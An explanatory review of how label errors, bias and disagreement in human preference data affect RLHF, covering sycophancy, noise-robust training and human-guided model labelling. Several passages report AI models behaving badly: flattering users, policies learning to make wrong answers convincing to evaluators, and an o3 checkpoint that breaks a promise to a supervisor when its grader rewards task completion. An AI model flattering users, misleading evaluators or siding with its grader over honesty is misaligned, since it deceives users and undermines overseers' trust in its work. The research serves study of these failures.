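Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the origin of sycophancy in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They used GPT-4 to rate how the two responses in each comparison differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and how well they matched the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. It was right on 71.3% of held-out comparisons, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

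No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful responses were also preferred more often, other things being equal.

A small bias in the labels can grow in training. If people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal responses 56% of the time, 6 points above chance, the Bradley-Terry model gives a reward gap of 0.24. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the exact solution to the training objective multiplies the odds of the flattering response over the other by about 11.

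However, agreeing with a user is often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three datasets. A language model graded how far each response endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. On two test sets, its labels for inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92% and 93% of the time. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

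| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that these results weaken the idea that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. Much of the preference appears where agreement is appropriate. But the largest number in the table is for Chatbot Arena users and invalid claims about morals or relationships, where a model should disagree. Arena users vote for whichever answer they like, while Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of differing values. The analysis did not adjust for other features of the responses, so the preferred ones may also have been better in other ways.

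Length and confidence can mislead labellers too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed responses that were long or assertive. Labellers prefer longer answers only on average, as the disagreements over the necklace answers show, but a reward model that gives each response one score for all labellers learns that average preference.

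### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues studied how training a policy on rewards with such flaws affects human judgement of its outputs. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. For 250 questions per task, the evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which version of the model had produced them.

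The question-answering policies were trained with a reward model based on either Chatbot Arena votes or human judgements of similar arguments. The programming policy was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated human evaluators, who in a pilot study had tested each program with only 2.4 simple cases on average.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs they accepted |
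|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. Evaluators spent at least as much time on outputs produced after training but accepted more of the wrong ones. Some answers quoted invented statistics. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

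Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and dispute what these results mean. The software had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from the text the policy received. The reward model received none of the passage, so the policy could only learn to sound right. The software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

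They then reran the Arena-vote version with the full passage, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model and step-by-step reasoning but shortened the policy's passages again and hid them from the reward model, the policy learned little, so the gain depended on the full passage. The policy's accuracy still did not fall as its reward rose, though. They tested only this one setting and did not repeat the human study.

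*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a second version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that shortened inputs are common in popular training software. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. This fairly describes much labelling, but it does not justify hiding the passage from the policy. The human measurements still show that experienced people accept many wrong answers from a policy that has learned to be plausible, but not how often ordinary training produces such a policy when the necessary information is available.

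### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an account in May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

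The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and it released the update on the strength of the automated tests and user feedback.

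The user trial compared the new model with the old one by measuring whether people liked the result. If people like flattery, a more flattering model scores higher in such a trial, even though the trial should detect flattery as a fault. Adding more users would have made the result more precise but still misleading.

The episode shows that a model can become plainly worse while its users' ratings look favourable. It is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings, because OpenAI also changed its handling of memory and its training data in the same update, and it published no version trained without the new signal. Thumbs ratings also differ from paid comparisons, since a user rates one response, often about their own life, and only some users leave ratings. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading systems, but doubt that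 the evidence applies to hired annotators.

### Instructions, training and expertise

The way developers ask for labels changes the labels they get. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using randomised experiments in a simple game. People learned how many points each event was worth, then compared two short routes for a delivery vehicle. They could prefer the route that had collected more points so far, or the one with better decisions given what lay ahead.

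Showing people one of these two quantities for each route moved their choices towards it, although nobody told them to use it. Training people to apply one of the two rules also worked, with ten people in each group. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were statistically significant only in some settings. When people trained in one game and then labelled another, only the points rule carried over. The researchers suspect that people taught the other, harder rule were tired from learning it and then a new game.

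Everyone in these experiments had the same scoring rules, so the goal stayed fixed while the labels changed. People who trained on the points rule followed it closely, but reward functions learned from their labels performed comparatively poorly, so consistent labels did not guarantee better learning. The game involves sequences of moves, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to comparisons of chatbot answers.

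Language-model data show signs of similar influences. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one contractor mostly called a response "better" or "much better", while those from another more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained people differently, or that the second group's prompts were easier. For an earlier dataset, Nvidia told annotators to judge substance, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that only 5.9% of their written reasons mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned factors such as matching the user's views. The instructions probably helped, but annotators may not notice when flattery sways them, and few would report it if they did.

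There is little evidence that experts label better than crowdworkers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowdworkers with three human coders on texts from 14 published papers. On a scale like kappa, crowdworkers' agreement with the coders averaged only 0.20, while language models averaged 0.33. Those tasks involved classifying text rather than choosing between responses. HelpSteer3 required annotators to have degrees or work experience for its science and programming comparisons. Agreement there was almost the same as on general prompts, but HelpSteer3's filtering would hide any difference.

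Expertise should help most when a question has an answer that an expert can check. In the study of research reports, the experts' kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts. Experts can use their knowledge to determine what a regulation requires, but not which account of a painting is more engaging. But even the experienced evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study accepted most of the wrong answers that the model gave about passages after it was trained.

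### Keeping disagreement in the data

If much disagreement is not error, replacing it with a majority vote discards information. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. "1957" is right for the Federation of Malaya, and "1963" is when Malaysia was formed, with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore included. A label that picks one date treats the other as inferior.

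Their study asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, without making them choose between the responses. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority of the three people who judged them. This shows that forced choices often hide that both responses are good enough. The 79% figure alone is weak evidence of cultural differences, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting each one at random at that rate would have produced two or more majority-approved responses on about 80% of prompts. The case for distinct local viewpoints depends on the participants' written reasons.

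Ordinary reward models lose information about how much labellers disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained one on averaged HelpSteer2 scores, which run from 1 to 5. It predicted a gap of 1.57 points between responses when labellers agreed and 1.34 when they were sharply divided. Models that predicted a spread of scores rather than a single score were better at identifying comparisons that divided labellers.

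Telling mistakes from real disagreement requires keeping individual labels, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends publishing them along with information about who gave them. Having several labels per prompt also helps. The Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people labelled. If ten people each independently make a mistake 15% of the time, four or more will choose the wrong answer on only about 5% of prompts. A six-to-four split is therefore more likely to reflect a close call or real disagreement than several mistakes.

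The practical objection is that a policy must still answer. It can sometimes satisfy both sides, for instance by giving both Malaysian dates or asking what the user meant, but it can't both comply with a request and refuse it. If developers train one model for each viewpoint or adapt answers to each user, they still have to decide which viewpoints to accommodate, and adapting to users risks more flattery.

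When labellers disagree, training on their pooled labels usually favours the majority heavily. If 60% of labellers prefer A and 40% prefer B, and the starting policy gives them equally often, the exact solution at β = 0.1 chooses A over B about 98% of the time. Some developers might want that, but others might prefer B if the minority finds A seriously harmful and the majority barely minds either way. Ordinary preference labels record how many people prefer each response but not how much they care, so a developer who wants to consider both has to ask labellers for more than a choice.

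## Experiments that corrupt or clean the labels

Disagreement between labellers gives a rough idea of how many labels are wrong, but not of how much the wrong ones harm the fine-tuned model. Researchers can measure that harm by reversing a known share of the labels in a fixed set of comparisons, then testing the resulting model against one trained on the original labels. The prompts, responses and number of comparisons stay the same, so any drop in performance beyond chance variation comes from the reversed labels.

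### How performance falls as errors increase

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early version of this experiment in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used a simulated labeller with 11 billion parameters and two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. They made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong and trained a small policy on them with DPO. The simulated labeller then judged how often the policy's responses beat the starting model's.

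When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, a ten-point increase in the percentage of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong, since the policy won more than half of its comparisons. At 50%, where the labels are random, training made the policy slightly worse than the starting model.

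The curve has the shape that theory predicts. Random errors at rate e multiply the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2e)².

| Error rate | Equivalent share of error-free labels | Halvings of the dataset since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | |
| 10% | 64% | 0.6 |
| 20% | 36% | 0.8 |
| 30% | 16% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 4% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0% | No limit |

If performance drops by a similar amount each time the dataset halves, it should fall slowly at first and then steeply. The rule also helps explain why training worked with 45% of labels wrong. The team labelled four comparisons for each of the roughly 93,000 entries in the summarisation training data, so even 1% of the total is about 3,700 error-free comparisons.

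Gao and colleagues produced the errors by flipping labels at random, by drawing choices from Bradley-Terry probabilities, and by adding random errors to the scores before comparing them. At any given error rate, the three methods did similar harm. This is surprising because Bradley-Terry errors fall mostly on near-ties, where a mistake should matter less. But to reach high error rates, the team had to make the Bradley-Terry choices much more random. In the summarisation task, a Bradley-Terry labeller with a 10% error rate would almost never misjudge a pair whose rewards differed by 4 points. At a 40% error rate, it would misjudge that pair about 26% of the time, making its errors much more like random flips.

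### Why the same flips hurt some datasets more than others

Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained four reward models on each. With Chatbot Arena votes or the model-labelled UltraFeedback, every model kept at least 92% of its best accuracy. The models kept 85% to 94% with SafeRLHF and 79% to 93% with Anthropic's comparisons.

Shen and colleagues call all four datasets extremely noise invariant, but percentages of the best accuracy understate the losses, because a model that guesses is still right half the time. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing achieves 71% of that, and a model that keeps 79% of it is right only 55% of the time. The worst result, for Llama2-7B on Anthropic's data, may therefore have been close to guessing.

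Mistakes already in the data could explain part of the difference between datasets. If 5% of labels are wrong initially, flipping 30% at random leaves 32% wrong, and the set is worth as much as an error-free set 13% of its size. If 25% are wrong initially, the same flipping leaves 40% wrong and reduces that figure to 4%. Shen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's labels contained more errors before any were flipped, because the confidence of reward models trained on them fell faster as flips were added. But confidence also fell quickly in models trained on Arena votes, even though their accuracy hardly fell.

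The reward model's accuracy stayed roughly level until 30% to 40% of labels were flipped, but its predicted probabilities moved steadily towards 50%. An experiment that measures only accuracy would miss this loss of confidence, which matters because policy training depends on the size of the reward gaps.

Sensitivity to corrupted labels also depends on the subject. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced 25%, 50% and 75% of the training labels with random ones. Scores on the safety part of RewardBench went from 88.5% to 87.8% and then 74.3%, while scores on difficult chat questions went from 67.8% to 63.6% and then 54.8%. The paper suggests that safety preferences are clearer and so survive more corruption. However, reasoning scores fell by ten points and then recovered completely at the highest level of corruption, so ten-point differences within one category may be due to chance.

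### Three ways to train on faulty labels

Ordinary safeguards against overfitting don't solve the problem. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty generally didn't help and sometimes hurt. Increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made results significantly worse. Three methods published in 2026 use more specific assumptions about the errors.

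| Method | What the developer must set | What it assumes | Errors in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected loss | An upper limit on the error rate | Each pair has one right answer, and labels are right more often than wrong | Random flips added to real labels |
| Optimal transport | The share of labels to keep | Similar responses deserve similar labels | Flips added to fairly clean ratings |
| Bayesian reward model | How strongly to favour simple explanations | A few recurring qualities explain most preferences | Random flips, and a real bias towards length |

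**Corrected loss.** Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, train the model to predict the label as recorded, including possible flips. Apart from a constant, their loss is

loss = −log[(1 − e) × σ(gap) + e × σ(−gap)]

where "gap" is the reward of the response labelled as preferred minus that of the other. The ordinary loss corrects the model most strongly when it confidently disagrees with a label. The new loss nearly ignores such labels, because they are probably mistakes. If e is 20% and the model puts the preferred response 5 points below the other, the correction is about 50 times weaker than usual.

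Robust DPO needs an accurate estimate of the flip rate, but in theory this loss needs only an upper limit. In practice, the team tuned the setting. They tested both losses with Llama-3.2-3B, using GPT-5 to compare each policy's responses with the starting model's.

| Task and added flips | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue, 0% | 85.4% | 88.0% | 90.8% |
| Helpful dialogue, 20% | 80.4% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
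| Helpful dialogue, 40% | 69.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% |
| Summaries, 0% | 72.2% | 85.9% | 86.3% |
| Summaries, 20% | 64.6% | 83.5% | 85.3% |
| Summaries, 40% | 56.1% | 77.3% | 77.2% |

Wang and colleagues take the gains on data without added flips as evidence that the loss also corrects human labeling mistakes. That is possible, but IPO, a method with no correction for flips, scored 86.5% on the same summaries. Most of the 14-point gain over ordinary DPO could therefore come from avoiding a weakness of DPO unrelated to wrong labels.

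The proof that an upper limit is enough assumes every pair has a single right answer. If labellers split 60–40 because their tastes differ, and the developer sets the limit at 40%, the loss treats the minority as mistaken. The model then learns a reward gap as large as training allows, although the split corresponds to a gap of only 0.4.

Pan and colleagues use optimal transport to find labels that clash with the labels of similar responses, in data where single responses are rated good or bad. Their method matches each labelled response to the reward model's predictions for responses with a similar meaning. The penalty for a match is higher when the meanings are further apart or when the label and the prediction disagree. The method matches only a fixed share of the data, keeping the total penalty as low as possible, and training skips the rest. Keeping a share of about one minus the label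 error rate worked best, so the developer needs a fair estimate of that rate.

The team flipped some labels in three datasets and left the test ratings unchanged. On HelpSteer, the team's method reduced the average squared error from 0.083 with ordinary training to 0.063. On a safety dataset, the error fell from 0.089 to 0.057, although the best rival method reached 0.062. Policies trained with the resulting reward model improved less. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model resists harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B's safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

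Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when labelling errors resemble a real pattern. For example, if most labellers approve answers with dead web links, a careful labeller's objection looks like the mistake, and the method is likely to discard it.

**Bayesian reward model.** *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward model's last layer so that the reward is a sum of up to 1,024 non-negative factors. Training pushes most of these factors towards zero, which is meant to keep those that explain many preferences and drop those that fit only accidents in the data. The method needs no estimate of the error rate.

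With 40,000 training comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from 66.0% to 71.8% when 25% of labels were flipped, and from 68.8% to 74.2% when none were. The flips therefore lowered accuracy by 2.8 points without the method and 2.4 points with it. With 400,000 comparisons, they lowered it by 2.6 points in both cases. At this error rate, the method mainly improves the reward model in general and hardly reduces the damage from flips. Duan and colleagues report a larger advantage, of up to 16.7%, when 40% of labels were flipped.

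They also tested the reward model's bias toward longer responses, which it had learned from the original labels. On a set of hard comparisons where the worse response was longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12, but accuracy rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%. The model still picked the worse response more often than not, so weakening the correlation with length was not enough to make it favour the better one.

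### When the errors lean one way

Randomly flipped labels are the easiest errors to overcome, because they give the model nothing consistent to learn. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that labellers who share working conditions may make the same mistakes, concentrated on particular kinds of prompt.

A simulation design in *ABC-Align* (2026) is useful for comparing a consistent bias with random flips. The true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, and the labeller adds a fixed vector in a random direction to the true weights. If this vector is as long as the true weight vector and at right angles to it, the labeller's weights point 45 degrees away from the true ones, and it ranks 45/180, or 25%, of pairs wrongly. A reward model trained on its labels approaches the same 25% error as labels accumulate. If a quarter of the labels were flipped at random instead, about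 four times as many labels would make up for the flips.

The damaging label errors are those that change which response wins, so some consistent errors are harmless. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, shifting all the ratings in the same direction barely changed the results. A labeller who slightly overstates every preference still puts the responses in the right order.

Besides the particular biases of its grader, the person or program that scores its responses, a policy may learn a more general strategy of finding out what the grader rewards and doing that. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI looked for this strategy in four saved training stages of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). The stages came from a run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

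A model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developer when the grader and developer want the same thing. To separate the two cases, the team wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader and developer disagreed. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the model tends to follow the grader, each copy should use the style that the grader prefers in its training documents.

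Across 14 coding tests, models from later stages of training sided more with the grader when the documents set it against users, leadership or EU law, which was included as a control. When the documents set any two of those other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

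The effect was larger when honesty was at stake. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. A late-stage version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time when the documents instead said that the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished. For an early-stage version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

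This experiment flipped no labels, and it used automatic graders rather than people comparing responses. It also depended on false beliefs that the team had deliberately taught the model. But it shows a risk that label-flipping experiments can't detect. If a policy has learned to follow its grader, correct labels on ordinary cases reward it for doing so, and it may behave badly only where the grader's preferences differ from the developer's. Højmark and colleagues therefore warn that adding more varied training cases may not remove this tendency.

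### Discarding doubtful pairs or keeping more data

Discarding doubtful comparisons removes information as well as mistakes. By the rule for random errors, a set with 30% of its labels wrong carries roughly as much information as an error-free set 16% of its size. Discarding half of the set is then an improvement only if the error rate in the remaining half is below about 22%, which means more than 38% of the discarded labels must have been wrong. Even then, giving the doubtful half less weight could be better than discarding it.

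Gao and colleagues tested filters of different strictness. They kept only pairs whose scores were far enough apart for a Bradley-Terry labeller to be confident of the winner, and did not replace the pairs they removed. Requiring 80% confidence removed more than half the data but improved the policy when errors came from Bradley-Terry choices or inaccurate scores. It didn't help against random flips, which are equally common among easy and difficult pairs. Requiring 99% confidence made results worse in every case because too little data remained. The filters used the simulated labeller's true scores, which developers of real systems don't have.

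Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, tested a similar filter on about 120,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons. They trained a reward model on all of them and used it to measure the score gap between the two responses in each comparison. They then trained new models on the 40% to 100% of comparisons with the widest gaps, and compared these with models trained on random subsets. They report that the gain in quality could outweigh the loss in quantity. To check the filter, they had GPT-4 judge 512 comparisons 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with 83% of the human labels in the fifth with the widest gaps, and with fewer than half in the fifth with the narrowest.

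This filter mainly removes pairs whose two responses get similar scores, and these pairs are not always mislabelled. It ignores which response the labeller chose, so it keeps a pair with a wide score gap even when the label contradicts the reward model. It also keeps the pairs that most clearly show a shared bias, because the first reward model learns from the same labels and gives those pairs wide gaps.

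Shen and colleagues compared pairs of dissimilar responses with the same number of random pairs. The dissimilar pairs often helped their smallest reward model, which had 350 million parameters, but made little difference to those with a billion or more. For the larger models, discarding similar pairs would shrink the dataset for little benefit.

The best choice also depends on what the developer wants to improve. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, trained policies on labels that recorded which of two comparisons showed the stronger preference. When they represented every original comparison equally, accuracy on test comparisons was about 8 points higher than with the nearest standard method. When stronger preferences appeared more often, accuracy was lower but the policy wrote better responses, which fits the emphasis in *Llama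 2* on telling clearly different responses apart.

A narrow gap can also mean that the reward model has not yet learned what separates two responses. If few comparisons involve fabricated quotations, the model may score both responses in each pair about equally, and a filter would then discard the only examples from which the model could learn the difference. A developer could keep those pairs and have more people label them, but this is expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that measuring an even split to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes 97 labels.

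## Labels written by other models under human guidance

Projects can rarely afford to collect 97 human labels for every doubtful comparison. It is cheaper for people to label a small set, write down what they want, and have a language model label the rest. This largely removes the limit on the number of labels. Whether it also lowers the error floor depends on how systematic the model's mistakes are, because a systematic mistake will recur across millions of labels.

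### Written principles and graded rules

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used human labels for helpfulness but a model's labels for harmlessness. In the first stage, a chatbot answered harmful requests, then criticised and rewrote its answers using a written principle. The developers fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of new answers using one of 16 principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. The probability it gave to each answer became the label. Training on an 80% label moves the gap between the two answers' rewards towards log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, whereas training on a 100% label keeps widening the gap.

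The reward model learned from about 183,000 of these harmlessness labels and 135,000 human helpfulness labels. Crowdworkers judged the resulting policy less harmful than one trained only on human labels, at a similar level of helpfulness. When the labelling model reasoned step by step before choosing, its labels were overconfident, with probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and training on them led to extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better.

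OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes a way to state what people want in more detail. OpenAI had found that labellers could misread general instructions. For example, when they compared answers to users who mentioned self-harm, some preferred answers with a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Correcting a mistake like this could mean collecting the labels again.

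The new method splits the desired behaviour into statements that are true or false of a response, such as "contains a brief apology" or "judges the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and training adds a weighted sum of these estimates to the usual reward. Researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand, to tune the grading model's instructions. On a combined measure of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, the policy scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a policy trained on human safety labels. Developers can change the desired behaviour by editing a rule and grading the responses again. The approach suits behaviour that people can describe in advance, such as apologising, better than qualities that are harder to specify, such as humour.

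Model-written data has since become common. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million public comparisons for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. More than 99% contained prompts or responses from language models, and models had also supplied many of the labels. Their project is the most detailed test so far of how much human checking such data needs.

### How Skywork used human labels to guide models

Skywork's team called human-verified labels *gold* and model-written ones *silver*. Before anyone judged a pair of responses, a language model described the type of task, whether the choice was objective, how controversial it was, which qualities the user probably wanted, and how to judge that particular pair. Human annotators checked these descriptions and chose the better response. They had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code. They could consult other models but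 had to make the final decision themselves.

The team began with 80,000 comparisons and repeated the following cycle eight times:

1. Train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
2. For gold pairs that the reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, retrieve similar pairs from a pool of unverified comparisons. If the model gives the better response a probability p of 50% or less, retrieve up to eight. Otherwise retrieve 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs when p is 60% and one when p is 95%.
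3. For each retrieved pair, find similar gold pairs and show them, with their human labels, to several language models. Each model answers more than once, and the combined answer becomes the silver label.
4. Add newly verified human labels to the gold set.

Suppose the reward model scores an answer with a fabricated quotation higher than the alternative, and a gold label corrects this. The second step finds other pairs that involve quotations. In the third step, the labelling models are given the human verdict on the fabricated quotation before they judge the new pairs. One human label can therefore influence several model-written labels in an area where the reward model is known to be weak.

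This first stage covered fewer than a million comparisons. The second stage filtered the rest without any human labelling. The team trained a separate "gold" reward model on all the human-verified labels. A comparison passed if its original label agreed with the gold reward model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language models. The team kept 26 million comparisons and discarded 14 million.

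Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, worked for about nine months. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. That pace would give roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, less than 0.5% of the comparisons the team kept. Liu and colleagues also give a looser upper limit of 500,000 human-verified comparisons, about 2% of those kept. Even 120,000 labels at $0.70 each would cost less than $100,000, although the researchers who helped with labelling were unpaid.

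### What the human labels contributed

The best standard Skywork reward model has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven tests, while the best earlier open model has 70 billion and averaged 73.8. Llama-3.1-8B also did better on four chat benchmarks when trained with the new reward model, averaging 40.9, compared with 34.4 with the stronger of two earlier Skywork models.

Most labels in the reward-model tests came from models or automatic checks, which could favour a reward model trained on similar labels. The team therefore also tested the reward model on a private set of human judgements. It matched the human judgements 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

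More data alone did not explain the improvement. In an early version with 16 million comparisons, adding 12 million unfiltered ones to the starting set did not improve the reward model. After filtering, a model trained on about 290,000 comparisons beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Unfiltered data yielded much smaller gains than the steady ones earlier studies found from human labels, perhaps because so many of these labels came from models and contradicted one another.

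To measure what human guidance added, the team repeated the first stage using only the reward model and unguided language models as filters. The table gives average test scores. For the rows marked "reversed", the team also trained on the rejected comparisons after swapping their labels.

| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no filtering | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
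| Filtered by models alone, rejects reversed | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, rejects reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Without human guidance, the final score was 4.8 points lower when the team only filtered the data and 8.5 points lower when it also reversed the rejected labels. The gap widened because reversal added 4 points with human guidance but only 0.3 without it. Reversing a label helps only if the original was wrong, so the unguided models were probably rejecting many correct labels.

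This test may understate the human contribution. The unguided version reused the comparisons from each round, and the team had found many of those by looking for cases like those where the reward model disagreed with people. But the team did not repeat the second stage without human guidance, so it is unknown whether the gap would have lasted with tens of millions of comparisons.

The first-round results were similar. Filtering by unguided models raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Showing the models similar gold examples raised it by a further 0.9 points. Human filtering raised the average by 2.3 points from the starting score.

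The annotators also needed help. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their work raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4, a smaller gain than the differences of up to 0.6 points between the experiment's sets of comparisons. With the model-written descriptions of each pair, the score reached 72.1, and with search engines and the other tools it reached 74.2. The valuable labels came from people working with models, so the experiment does not show that unaided human judgement would have been enough.

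Guided models matched the gold labels more often than people working without tools did.

| Labeller | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human guidance and similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

The guided models could have reached 93% partly by reproducing the annotators' habits, so this result does not establish that they judged better than people. The gold labels came from people who had used similar models, and the examples showed the guided models how those people tended to decide.

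Annotators also avoided many of the hardest disagreements by prioritizing objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarding those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues found in early experiments that mixing opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting. Their results are therefore strongest for questions with a checkable answer and weaker for questions on which people want different things.

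### When a model outperforms its teacher

The combined votes of the language models that wrote Skywork's silver labels scored an average of 86.0 on the same seven tests. The 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 88.6 when its training data included the reversed comparisons. A model can therefore do better than the models that labelled its data, although human labels also helped in this case.

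Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied this effect without human help in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels. The small model stood in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The researchers measured the result as

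gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the strong model's score when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students usually outperformed their teachers. With an added loss that reinforced the student's own confident answers, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. Results were much weaker on the preference comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the setting closest to ordinary RLHF, where students typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

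A student model can improve on its teacher because the teacher's random mistakes average out in training. But the student can learn the teacher's systematic mistakes. For example, if a teacher mislabels 20% of comparisons, always ones where the worse answer is longer, a student that learns this pattern will also be wrong 20% of the time.

*Trust Functions* (2026) credits Charikar and colleagues (2024) with relating the improvement to *misfit*, the amount by which the trained student still disagrees with its teacher. For squared error, the basic result is

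student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.08. The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Training picks the function closest to the teacher's labels among those the student can represent. If the student can also represent the truth, and the average of any two functions it can represent, then the lines from the student's function to the truth and to the teacher meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from teacher to truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

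Under the formula, the benefit disappears when a student can reproduce all of its teacher's mistakes, because its misfit is then zero and the guarantee is only that it will be no worse than the teacher. This is a problem for very capable students, which can learn patterns in a teacher's mistakes that a simpler model would miss.

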